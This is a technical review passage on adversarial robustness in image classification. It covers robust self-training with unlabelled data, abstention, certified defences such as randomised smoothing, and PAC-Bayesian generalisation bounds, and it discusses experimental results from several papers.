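A classifier must be able to abstain to have any guarantee, because some inputs are unlike anything in the training data. If every training image were the same photograph of a cat, the learner would have no basis for labelling a picture of a dog.

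The learner needs the test inputs because an attacker needs only one mistake. Suppose h is wrong on one image in a thousand. The attacker finds such an image and submits it 10,000 times, which raises the error rate from 0.1% to 100%. An abstention rule fixed in advance may well accept this image, since it can look like the training data. Only the number of copies is unusual, and the learner can't see that without the test inputs.

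Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, searches the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a fraction η of the test inputs, counting only inputs where the algorithm does not already abstain. If it finds one, it abstains wherever c and h disagree, then searches again until no such classifier is left. Each round removes more than a fraction η of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/η rounds.

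It makes few errors because the true labelling function is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share η of the remaining test inputs, the true function would be a suitable c, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

It also rarely abstains on unaltered images, because it never abstains on a training example. By VC theory, a rule built from at most 1/η such disagreements and consistent with m training examples abstains on at most about V/(mη) of fresh images from P, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller η therefore means fewer errors but more abstentions. The bounds on errors and abstentions are equal at η = √(V/m), which explains the rate in the theorem.

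For m = n, and with probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of test inputs that the classifier answers wrongly and the share of original test inputs on which it would abstain are at most

√( (2V/m) · log₂(2m) ) + log₂(1/δ)/m.

With V = 10 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.47 for 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, 0.17 for 10,000 of each and 0.02 for a million of each. Without an attack, ordinary VC bounds shrink like V/m instead of √(V/m), so protecting against arbitrary inputs takes many more examples.

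The second limit applies to the test inputs as they were before the attack. An attacker who replaces 30% of them can cause abstentions on up to an additional 30% of the test inputs. This is unavoidable, since the replacements may be inputs that no learner could classify. If the test inputs come from a different distribution Q, the abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus TV(P, Q). For generated images, the earlier estimate of this distance was 0.98 or more, so the classifier might abstain on nearly all of them.

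Labelled and unlabelled examples cannot replace each other here. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, errors and abstentions together are at least of order

√( V / min(m, n) ).

A developer with 1,000 labels and a million test inputs is thus no better off, up to a constant factor, than one with 1,000 of each. The developer needs the labels to narrow down the true function, and the test inputs to find out where the attacker has concentrated.

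The guarantee also weakens quickly if no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one is wrong on a share ν of both training and test data, no method can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √ν. If ν is 1%, errors and abstentions may therefore be about 10%, ignoring constants.

### An attacker with one budget for all images

An attacker with a single budget for the whole distribution falls between one with a separate limit for each image and one with no limits. The budget might, for example, cap the average distance at ε, which lets the attacker move some images far if it moves others less. Suppose every image lies 0.2 from the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who can move each image by up to 0.1 causes no errors, but one who can move images by 0.1 on average can move half of them by 0.2 and cause errors on 50%. Any attack that moves each image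 by at most ε also fits an average budget of ε, so a guarantee against the attacker with the average budget also holds against the one with a limit for each image.

*Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) uses this distributional view to train on labelled and unlabelled images together. As Zhai and colleagues describe it, the method gives each unlabelled image soft labels, which are weights on the possible classes, according to the loss under attack. Suppose an image has a worst-case loss of 0.2 if its label is "cat" and 1.5 if its label is "dog". One such rule makes the weights proportional to exp(−loss), which gives "cat" 0.79 and "dog" 0.21. Self-training with a single pseudo-label would put all the weight on "cat". Soft labels limit the damage if that first guess is wrong, but they depend on the classifier's own losses,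 so they will also be wrong if the classifier is confidently wrong about a whole cluster of images.

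## Experiments that vary the amount of data

Experiments on image classifiers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Comparing robust accuracy at different values of m and n shows how much adding data helps in practice.

### The first large tests of unlabelled images

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10. The added images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web pictures from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most pictures in that collection show none of the ten classes, so the researchers trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one per class and one for "none of these". They removed near-copies of test images, then kept the 50,000 images for each class that this classifier assigned to it most confidently.

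Robust self-training follows the same steps here as in the Gaussian model. An ordinary network, with 96.0% accuracy on test images, labels the new images, and a second network then goes through adversarial training on all the images. The baseline was TRADES, a leading adversarial training method, which used only the labelled images. With an attack budget of 8/255 per pixel, robust self-training raised robust accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5% and accuracy without an attack from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same 550,000 images gave 96.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% under one, so the extra images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

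A gain in accuracy under one attack can disappear under a better one. Carmon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the vote is clear enough, no attack within a certain distance can change it. Adding the unlabelled images raised the guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% at a budget of 2/255.

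On SVHN they could also measure the effect of leaving out the labels, because that dataset comes with 531,000 additional labelled images. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, training on the 73,000 core images alone gave a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding the additional images without their labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding them with their labels raised it to 86.4%.

Uesato and colleagues tested self-training in the same year, starting from far fewer labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best method without unlabelled data reached a robust accuracy of 32.5%. Adding 32,000 training images raised this to 54.1% without their labels and to 55.5% with them. On SVHN, with 1,000 labelled images and a perturbation budget of 0.01, adding 60,000 images raised robust accuracy from 66.0% to 84.4% without their labels and to 86.2% with them.

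They write that unlabelled images gave over 97% of the improvement that labelled images gave on both datasets. That percentage appears to be the ratio of the final accuracies, such as 54.1/55.5. The share of the improvement is lower, at 94% on CIFAR-10 (21.6 of 23.0 points) and 91% on SVHN (18.4 of 20.2 points), though unlabelled images were still nearly as good as labelled ones.

The gain per image depends heavily on how many images the developer already has.

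| Experiment | Images before | Unlabelled images added | Gain in robust accuracy | Points per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 21.6 | 0.68 |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN | 1,000 | 60,000 | 18.4 | 0.31 |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 73,000 | 531,000 | 10.7 | 0.020 |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 7.1 | 0.014 |

The same decline appears within the last experiment. When Carmon and colleagues used only 100,000 of their 500,000 unlabelled images, they got roughly half of the full gain, so each of the other 400,000 contributed on average about a quarter as much as each of the first 100,000. With 40,000 unlabelled images, robust accuracy was lower than with none. They suspect that their training settings, which they had not adjusted for each amount of data, were poorly suited to small unlabelled sets, and they warn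 against reading a trend into these points.

Altered copies of the labelled images were a poor substitute for new images. Carmon and colleagues tried two popular ways of making such copies, both of which clearly improve ordinary training. Blanking out part of each image raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2%, still below the accuracy of TRADES. Applying an automatically chosen mixture of distortions left it almost unchanged, at 47.4%.

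### How accurate the pseudo-labels have to be

To find out how much wrong pseudo-labels matter, Uesato and colleagues trained pseudo-labelling networks on between 500 and 20,000 images, with error rates ranging from 48% down to 7%. They then used each network to label 16,000 images and trained a robust classifier on these and 4,000 that were already labelled.

Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used no unlabelled images. Replacing the correct labels of half the images with random wrong ones lowered robust accuracy by less than 10 points. In ordinary training with pseudo-labels, by contrast, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.78 points.

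Their explanation is that unlabelled images mainly help the network learn to give the same answer to an image and its altered versions, and an image with the wrong label can still help with this. This explanation fits the decomposition of adversarial risk into ordinary risk and the share of unstable images, since only the ordinary risk involves true labels.

Carmon and colleagues varied the number of labels while keeping the total at 550,000 images. With 8,000 labels, robust self-training did about as well as TRADES did with 50,000, and with 2,000 labels it was only about two points worse. The method needs more labels than this, however, because the classifier that selected the 500,000 web images was trained on all 50,000 labels.

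### Which unlabelled images to add

Uesato and colleagues also drew images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but selected them differently. They kept pictures returned by a web search for one of the class names, then ranked them by the confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for one network size, with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The second attack is much stronger than the first.

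| Unlabelled web images | Accuracy without attack | 20-step attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered all three accuracies. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the many images in the larger set that do not resemble CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues gained seven points from a set of the same size and origin, which may be partly due to their "none of these" output. A classifier with only ten classes must assign every image to one of them, possibly with high confidence, even when the image belongs to none.

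The measured benefit also depends on the attack. The best set of web images added 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.8 under the stronger one, so a developer who tests only with the weaker attack would overestimate the benefit of these images more than sixfold.

Uesato and colleagues also trained models on 4,000 labelled images plus 32,000 unlabelled ones, taken either from the web or from CIFAR-10 itself. Robust accuracy was 48.6% with the web images and 54.1% with the CIFAR-10 images, so the web images gave about three quarters of the gain over training on the labelled images alone.

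Carmon and colleagues replaced varying fractions of their 500,000 unlabelled images with random ones. Adversarial training still gained noticeably from the unlabelled set when only half of the images were relevant. When none were relevant, it gained almost nothing but did not get worse. Training for randomised smoothing was more sensitive to irrelevant images, and fell below its baseline when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant.

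### PUAT against self-training

Zhang and colleagues compared PUAT with TRADES, robust self-training and DMAT, which trains on the labelled images plus images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. They randomly split each dataset into labelled and unlabelled parts three times and averaged the results. They set aside a fifth of the labelled images for tuning, which left 3,200 of the 4,000 labelled images in CIFAR-10 for fitting the networks.

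The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet32 are ten-class subsets of larger photograph collections, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Labelled m | Unlabelled n | TRADES | DMAT | Robust self-training | PUAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,000 | 29.5% | 22.0% | 21.6% | 37.4% |
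| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 12.0% | 2.7% | 13.4% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet32 | 1,000 | 11,850 | 15.6% | not tested | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 46,000 | 26.8% | 23.3% | 41.8% | 43.7% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 72,257 | 13.3% | 47.3% | 43.7% | 33.4% |

On CIFAR-10, PUAT's clearest advantage over robust self-training was in accuracy without an attack, at 83.0% compared with 71.8%. PUAT also exceeded the 80.2% that ordinary training reached on the labelled images alone. Under AutoAttack, PUAT led robust self-training by 1.9 points, which equals the standard deviation of robust self-training's result across the three splits. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255, the two methods differed by 0.4 points.

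Zhang and colleagues write that PUAT has the highest robust accuracy under every attack on every dataset, except in three cases with generated attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their table contradicts this for SVHN, where PUAT is 10 points behind robust self-training and 14 behind DMAT under AutoAttack.

PUAT leads on SVHN under projected gradient descent, with 59.2% accuracy. AutoAttack lowers that figure by 26 points, compared with 7 for robust self-training and 8 for DMAT. The simplest explanation is that projected gradient descent missed many of the PUAT network's errors. A misprint is also possible, since the table gives a standard deviation of 0.00 for this entry, while those for the other two methods are 0.2 and 1.6.

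The comparison between TRADES and robust self-training isolates the effect of unlabelled images better than the comparison with PUAT, because PUAT changes much else. The gain from self-training was −7.9 points on Tiny ImageNet and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, which have four unlabelled images per labelled one; 7.0 on ImageNet32 and 15.0 on CIFAR-10, which have about twelve; and 30.4 on SVHN, which has 72. The gain was larger at higher ratios, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

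Wrong pseudo-labels do not explain why self-training hurt performance on Tiny ImageNet. An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images misclassified 34% of test images on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 47% on ImageNet32, where self-training helped.

### What PUAT's data curve measures

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of labelled images on CIFAR-10, training PUAT both with and without the unlabelled images. Both versions became more accurate as labels were added, whether or not they were under attack. The version trained with unlabelled images was clearly better even when only 2% of the data had labels.

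Robust accuracy in this experiment is an average over four attacks: projected gradient descent, AutoAttack and two attacks that search a generator's outputs for images the classifier gets wrong, including the one by Song and colleagues. In the main CIFAR-10 results, PUAT scored 45.1% against projected gradient descent, 43.7% against AutoAttack, and 64.9% and 92.6% against the two generator-based attacks, which raised the average to 61.6%. A rise in the average could therefore come mostly from higher accuracy against the generator-based attacks.

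The experiment also tracked the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer a point is to its own group than to the nearest other group. For each class, the researchers grouped real images, generated images and images that the classifier assigned to that class. The coefficient rose with the number of labels, and they take this as evidence that the three distributions P, P_G and P_C move closer together.

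G_U compares the same attack, with the same budget, on generated and real images, and none of the results above measure it. The accuracies come from different attacks, so subtracting 45.1% from 92.6% mixes the effect of the starting images with the effect of the search method.

Zhang and colleagues also compare class counts, but this check misses errors that cancel out. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 200 per class, and counted how many the classifier assigned to each class. The counts ranged from 165 cats to 227 frogs, which they describe as approximately equal to the true counts. The total variation distance between the two sets of class proportions is 0.034, but mistaking a cat for a dog and a dog for a cat leaves the counts unchanged. If each image has one correct label and the classifier gives one answer, TV(P, P_C) equals the error rate, or about 0.17 for a network with 83% accuracy.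 The generator's counts match exactly only because Zhang and colleagues asked it for 200 images of each class.

### Training on generated images

The DMAT results show that generated training images may help little when the generator has few examples to learn from. DMAT adds generated images to the labelled images that TRADES uses. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 34 points higher than that of TRADES on SVHN, but lower by 3 points on CIFAR-10, 7 on Tiny ImageNet and 9 on CIFAR-100, where the generator had only 100 labelled images per class.

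Zhang and colleagues conclude that DMAT is unsuitable when labels are sparse. House numbers may be an exception, because digits vary less than animals and vehicles and a thousand examples may be enough to learn what new ones look like. The PUAT experiments deliberately provide few labels, so they do not test how well DMAT works with a generator trained on a full dataset.

On CIFAR-10, DMAT was worse than TRADES under AutoAttack, but its robust accuracy under the attack of Song and colleagues was 81.4%, compared with 64.6% for TRADES. Training on generated images seems to make a network more robust to generated attacks even when it does not help with small changes to real photographs.

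Zhang and colleagues also varied λ, the weight of attacked generated images in PUAT's training, trying 0, 1, 10 and 20 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy with and without an attack improved up to λ = 10, then fell at 20. The generated images can therefore help, but too much weight on them makes the classifier worse on real images.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also get worse without any change in the data. According to *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the difference between training and test error is larger under attack than without one. They also found that stopping training early reduces this problem, known as robust overfitting.

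When Carmon and colleagues tried to reproduce TRADES, robust accuracy on test images fell towards the end of training while accuracy without an attack continued to rise. With their own settings and no unlabelled images, the final network had a robust accuracy of 50.8%. Using the original settings and keeping the best network found during training gave 54.1%. With 500,000 unlabelled images, robust accuracy did not fall at the end of training.

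Training on generated attacks did not have the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that PUAT's robust accuracy on test images rose and then fell during training, whether or not it used generated attacks, so they also used early stopping. The generated attacks did prevent a similar decline in accuracy on unattacked images.

During such a run, m and n stay fixed, and so do the terms that contain them in a generalisation bound. The difference between training and test error still grows as training goes on, so the sample sizes alone do not determine the gap of a particular network. Choosing when to stop training can raise robust accuracy by several points.

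### When more data widen the difference between robust and standard classifiers

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compare how well a robust classifier and a standard one, both trained on the same m labelled examples, classify unattacked images. In their models, the robust classifier can fall further behind the standard one as m grows, although one might expect the difference to shrink.

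Their main model uses the two Gaussian clouds again. For example, suppose each image has a single coordinate x, with a class mean of μ = 1 or −1 and noise with standard deviation σ = 2. The classifier multiplies x by a weight w between −1 and 1 to get a score, and the loss is −y times the score. If u is the average of y · x over the labelled examples, standard training minimises −w · u, which gives w = 1 when u is positive and −1 when u is negative.

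An attacker who can shift the coordinate by ε adds ε · |w| to the loss, so adversarial training minimises −w · u + ε · |w|. It sets w to 1 if u is above ε, to −1 if u is below −ε, and to 0 in between, where no other weight gives a lower loss. The table gives the average of y times the score on new, unattacked images, so higher is better.

| Labelled examples m | Standard | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 0.9 | Robust, ε = 1.2 |
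|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

At ε = 0.9, the difference between the robust and standard classifiers widens from 0.03 with one example to 0.38 with 16, then narrows to 0.16 with 400. The robust classifier improves throughout, but the standard one improves faster at first.

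At ε = 1.2, the difference keeps widening as the number of examples grows. The true mean is 1, so as u settles near 1 it is increasingly likely to fall below ε, and the robust classifier stops using the coordinate. With few examples, the classifier sometimes uses the coordinate, but only because u happens to be above ε.

Chen and colleagues prove that the condition is whether ε is larger or smaller than μ. If ε is smaller, the difference grows at least as long as

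m < max( 3/2, 2 · ln( 1 / (1 − ε/μ) ) ) · (σ/μ)²,

and eventually shrinks to zero. In the example, this means at least up to about 6 examples for ε = 0.5, 18 for ε = 0.9 and 37 for ε = 0.99. If ε is larger than μ, the difference grows for every m.

With many coordinates, the condition applies to each one separately. In the Gaussian model of the earlier sections, the coordinates of μ behave like draws from a standard normal distribution, so at ε = 0.5 about 38% of them are smaller than ε in absolute value. In Chen and colleagues' setting, a robust classifier with unlimited data would ignore all of these coordinates and lose about 12% of the standard classifier's average score. More data cannot recover this loss, because ignoring weak coordinates makes the classifier robust.

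*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) makes a stronger claim about the same model. It states that when ε is slightly below μ, the robust classifier's own loss on unattacked images falls, rises and falls again as m grows. But for the classifier the paper defines, this loss can only fall. The classifier's average weight is the probability that u exceeds ε minus the probability that u is below −ε, and when ε is smaller than μ, more data raise the first probability and lower the second.

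The error seems to come from the formula for the robust weight. Hayes gives a version, credited to Chen and colleagues, that reverses the weight when u is within ε of zero instead of setting it to zero. If u = 0.6 and ε = 0.9, the worst-case loss is 0.3 for w = 1, 0 for w = 0 and 1.5 for w = −1, so the reversed weight is the worst of the three. With reversed weights, the average scores at ε = 0.9 would be 0.31, 0.34, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.68 down the table, which matches the claimed pattern. The same mistake would explain why Chen and colleagues' formula for the difference with unlimited data gives 2μ instead of the correct μ when ε is above μ. Their results on when the difference grows and shrinks still hold, because the mistake only doubles it.

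As the last column of the table shows, Min and colleagues are right that more data eventually hurt when ε is larger than μ. They also report the effect in simulations with linear regression and support vector machines, and prove it for the 0-1 loss in a simple model. In that model, each of N positions has one cat at height μ and one dog at height −μ, and the classifier draws a boundary whose height can vary between positions. Without any data, the boundary lies at height 0 and every image is on the correct side.

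Now suppose the attacker can move an image by more than 2μ. To protect a training image of a cat, the robust classifier has to lower the boundary past the dog at the same position, so it misclassifies the dog. Each position that appears in the training set therefore adds one error. With 100 positions and 100 training examples, about 63 positions appear, and the error rate is about 32%.

In this example, the attacker can turn a cat into exactly the image of a dog, so the true label is unclear and the altered image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The example is more a reason to avoid training with too large a budget than a reason to avoid collecting data. The Gaussian model is more relevant to small budgets, and it shows that a widening difference between robust and standard classifiers does not necessarily mean that more data harm the robust one.

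### Which results fit a 1/√m law

Bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality or Rademacher complexity shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. If robust accuracy followed the same law, it would be A − c/√N for N training images, where A is the robust accuracy with unlimited data and c is a constant.

Using true labels on CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 32.5% with 4,000 images and 55.5% with 36,000. These two results give c = 2,182 points and A = 67%. The formula then predicts a gain of 6.8 points when the number of images rises from 50,000 to 550,000. Carmon and colleagues gained 7.1 points. A logarithmic law, in which every doubling of the data adds the same number of points, would predict a gain of 25.

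The formula also predicts that the first 100,000 unlabelled images bring 60% of the full gain, and Carmon and colleagues found roughly half. But the two groups used different networks, training methods and attacks, so the close agreement may be partly luck. The same calculation fails on SVHN. Based on the results of Uesato and colleagues, it predicts that going from 73,000 to 604,000 labelled images adds 1.8 points, but Carmon and colleagues found a gain of 11.1. Carmon and colleagues used an attack budget about one and a half times as large, which may account for some of the difference.

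The 1/√m law does not seem to hold for labels alone. When Carmon and colleagues kept the total number of images fixed, increasing the labels from 2,000 to 8,000 added roughly two points, and increasing them from 8,000 to 50,000 added about seven. Under the law, the first increase should have added more than the second. The tests with wrong pseudo-labels suggest that this is because robustness depends on the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, which need not change with m in the same way as a sampling error.

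A law that depends only on the number of images also cannot describe the cases in which more images made results worse, such as the 500,000 web images of Uesato and colleagues or self-training on Tiny ImageNet. The bounds assume that all examples come from P, but web images do not. On Tiny ImageNet, the unlabelled images came from the same source as the labelled ones, so the decline must have another cause, perhaps in the training itself.

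The theory also bounds the difference between training and test performance, while these experiments report only test performance. With larger training sets, Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy was low even on the training images, so their network was too small to fit the data. They kept the same 200,000 web images and increased the network's depth from 34 layers to 70 and then 106. Robust accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 53.4% to 55.0% and then 56.3%, a larger gain than the added images had brought at the original depth. A larger class of networks usually increases the capacity term in a uniform-convergence bound.

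## What a bound says about a trained classifier

If a bound on a trained network's adversarial risk or adversary gap falls as m and n grow, a developer still needs several further steps to conclude that the network is robust, and any of them can fail.

### A small gap at a high level

As Pinot and colleagues point out, a generalisation gap measures only the difference between a network's error on training data and its error on new data. If a network fails on 60% of attacked training images and the gap is zero, it also fails on 60% of attacked new images. The adversary gap is also only a difference, with generated images in place of training images.

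A network can have a very small generalisation gap and still classify badly. A network that assigns every image to one class, as Mądry's smallest ones did, misclassifies about 90% of both the training and test digits in MNIST, so its training and test error rates are almost equal.

A bound can also fall while the risk stays the same. For a fixed network with an adversarial risk of 0.60, Hoeffding's inequality typically gives an upper bound of about 0.64 with 1,000 examples and 0.61 with 16,000, only because the extra examples make the estimate more precise. A further problem with the bound on the adversary gap is that it never falls below the trivial value.

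### When the attack misses the worst case

A weak attack gives too low an estimate of adversarial risk, and more data do not correct it. Suppose an attacker could fool a network on 60% of images, but the developer's attack succeeds on only 45%. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the developer will report an upper bound of 46.2% on the risk. With a million examples, the bound will be 45.1%, which is more precise but still about 15 percentage points below the true risk.

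This error can be much larger than the sampling error, as shown by PUAT's 26-point drop on SVHN under AutoAttack. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, a weak attack is enough to compute the attacked training loss, because the proof only needs that loss to be at least as high as the loss without an attack. But B_1 and the adversarial risk on generated images that the developer adds to the gap are both true worst-case losses.

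A certificate avoids the problem by replacing the worst-case loss with a number that is never lower. Randomised smoothing, the vote among noisy copies of an image, provides such a number. Suppose the noise on each pixel is normal with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, and p is above ½, no attack can change the vote by moving the image less than

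σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The most harmful boundary between classes is a flat one at right angles to this movement, and it lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by r/σ. With σ = 0.5, the safe distance is 0.26 for p = 0.7, 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

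The certified loss is 1 if the vote is wrong or the safe distance is smaller than the attacker's budget, and 0 otherwise. An attack gives a lower bound on the true error under attack, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If an attack fools the vote on 35% of test images and the certified loss is 1 on 50%, the true error under attack on these images is between 35% and 50%.

Pinot and colleagues prove a related guarantee for a classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image once and answers without a vote. If the attacker moves the image by a distance a, the total variation distance between the noisy images before and after is 2Φ(a/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability of an error can rise by at most that amount, which is 0.38 when a = σ = 0.5. Pinot and colleagues report networks with over 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10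 and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at a distance of 0.5.

### The price of a certificate

Smoothing certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, not the network itself, and the noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The developer also has to estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, by running the network many times. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can conclude only that p is at least 0.9993 (with an error probability of 0.001), which limits the certified safe distance to 1.6 for noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5.

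The certificate is weaker still against attacks that change every pixel. An attacker who can change each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can move the image a Euclidean distance of 8/255 · √3072 = 1.74, which is too far for even a unanimous vote to certify. At 2/255 the distance is only 0.43. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting distances in this way has nevertheless given state-of-the-art certified robustness to such attacks.

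The main alternative to smoothing uses a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much any of the network's scores can change per unit of distance the input moves. If the winning score leads by γ, an attacker must move the input at least γ/(2K) to change the answer, because the winning score can fall by at most K per unit while a rival score rises by at most K. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, contrasts such guarantees with adversarial training, which doesn't provide any.

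Finding a small K is difficult. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers is easy, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the product can be extremely loose for deep networks. For example, if γ = 5 and a network has ten layers with a limit of 2 each, the product is 1,024 and the guaranteed distance is 0.0024. If the network's true K were 10, using that value would guarantee a distance of 0.25. Estimates of K near each image are smaller, but they may be too low, so they cannot certify anything. Some researchers therefore design networks whose K is 1 by construction.

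### Testing on fresh images

A developer who wants a guarantee on the level of adversarial risk can set aside 10,000 labelled images, train on the rest and test the finished network once. Since the network is fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and at δ = 0.05 the margin is

√( ln 20 / 20,000 ) = 0.012.

If the certified loss is 1 on 4,000 of the images, the adversarial risk is at most 41.2%. The margin of 1.2 percentage points is the same for a linear classifier and a network with billions of parameters, and it does not depend on the training method. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take 1.5 million test images.

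For PUAT, such a test makes the adversary gap unnecessary. PUAT uses its generator as a substitute for natural images that the network has not observed, and fresh test images provide real ones. The average worst-case loss on these test images therefore estimates the adversarial risk under P directly, without the added term G_U.

The test covers much less than "robustness" suggests. If the developer uses an attack instead of a certificate, the result bounds only how often that attack succeeds, and another attack may succeed more often. The result also holds only for images from the distribution the test set was drawn from, so photographs from a different camera would need a new test.

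A classifier with a low average error can also have a high error on one class. With 1,000 test images in each of ten classes, the margin that holds for all ten error rates at once is 5.1 percentage points. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) bounds the error of the worst class for this reason.

The test also does not cover an attacker who can choose the starting image. If the adversarial risk is 41%, an attacker who tries natural images at random will find one that works after 2.4 tries on average.

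Finally, the inequality applies only to networks built without using the test images. Picking the best of 20 finished networks raises the margin only to 1.7 points. But if the developer redesigns a network after seeing its test results and tests it again on the same images, the new network depends on those images and the inequality no longer applies.

### Guarantees from the training images

Setting aside 10,000 labelled images is impossible for someone who has only 4,000. PAC-Bayesian bounds let a developer use the same images for training and for the guarantee. They apply to a distribution Q over networks, such as a trained network with noisy weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

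kl( average loss on the m examples ‖ risk ) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ prior) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

The kl on the left is the divergence between two error rates, as in Seldin's bound. The prior must not depend on these m examples. Suppose m = 15,000, δ = 0.01 and the average loss is 0.40. The bound on the risk is 0.42 if training leaves Q equal to the prior, 0.53 if the divergence between them is 500, and 0.78 if it is 5,000.

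Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first such bounds below 1 on ordinary error for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained a network on MNIST digits sorted into two classes, then adjusted the amount of noise on each weight to minimise the bound. The noisy network had a test error of 0.034 and a bound of 0.161. When they trained it on random labels, the divergence rose from about 5,000 to 200,000 and the bound rose to 1.35. The bound should be high in this case, because random labels contain no pattern that helps predict new ones.

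*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to attacks. Its classifiers are weighted votes of decision trees, not neural networks, for two-class tasks such as telling a 1 from a 7. About 7,000 images were used to train the trees and choose the prior, and 5,000 more to adjust the vote's weights and compute the bound. When the vote is wrong, trees holding at least half the weight are wrong, so doubling a bound on the trees' weighted average error gives a bound on the vote's error.

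They bound the error on a random perturbation rather than the worst one. To generate it, they run projected gradient descent against the prior's vote, with a distance budget of 1, and add a little random noise to the result. A stricter version draws 100 such perturbations and counts an error if any of them succeeds. The table compares their bounds with the errors on test images for the task of distinguishing 1s from 7s.

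| Training | Attack in the bound | Bound | Test error, same attack | Test error, ordinary gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | One random perturbation | 0.577 | 0.263 | 0.245 |
| Adversarial | One random perturbation | 0.065 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| No defence | Worst of 100 | 0.801 | 0.325 | 0.315 |
| Adversarial | Worst of 100 | 0.143 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

All four bounds are below 1, and those for adversarially trained votes are low. However, they bound the error on random perturbations, which Viallard and colleagues prove is at most the true adversarial risk, so the adversarial risk could exceed them. Viallard and colleagues also show that adding the total variation distance between the random and the worst perturbations would give an upper bound on adversarial risk, but that distance is very hard to estimate in practice.

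The first row shows how an ordinary attack can understate the risk. Random perturbations caused more errors than the gradient attack, although they should be the weaker test. The gradient attack must have missed some errors, unless the added noise pushed some images slightly over the budget.

### Non-vacuous bounds for neural networks

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, put the certified loss of a smoothed network into a PAC-Bayesian bound. This loss is never lower than the worst-case loss, so the result bounds the true adversarial risk for any attack that moves an image by less than a given distance.

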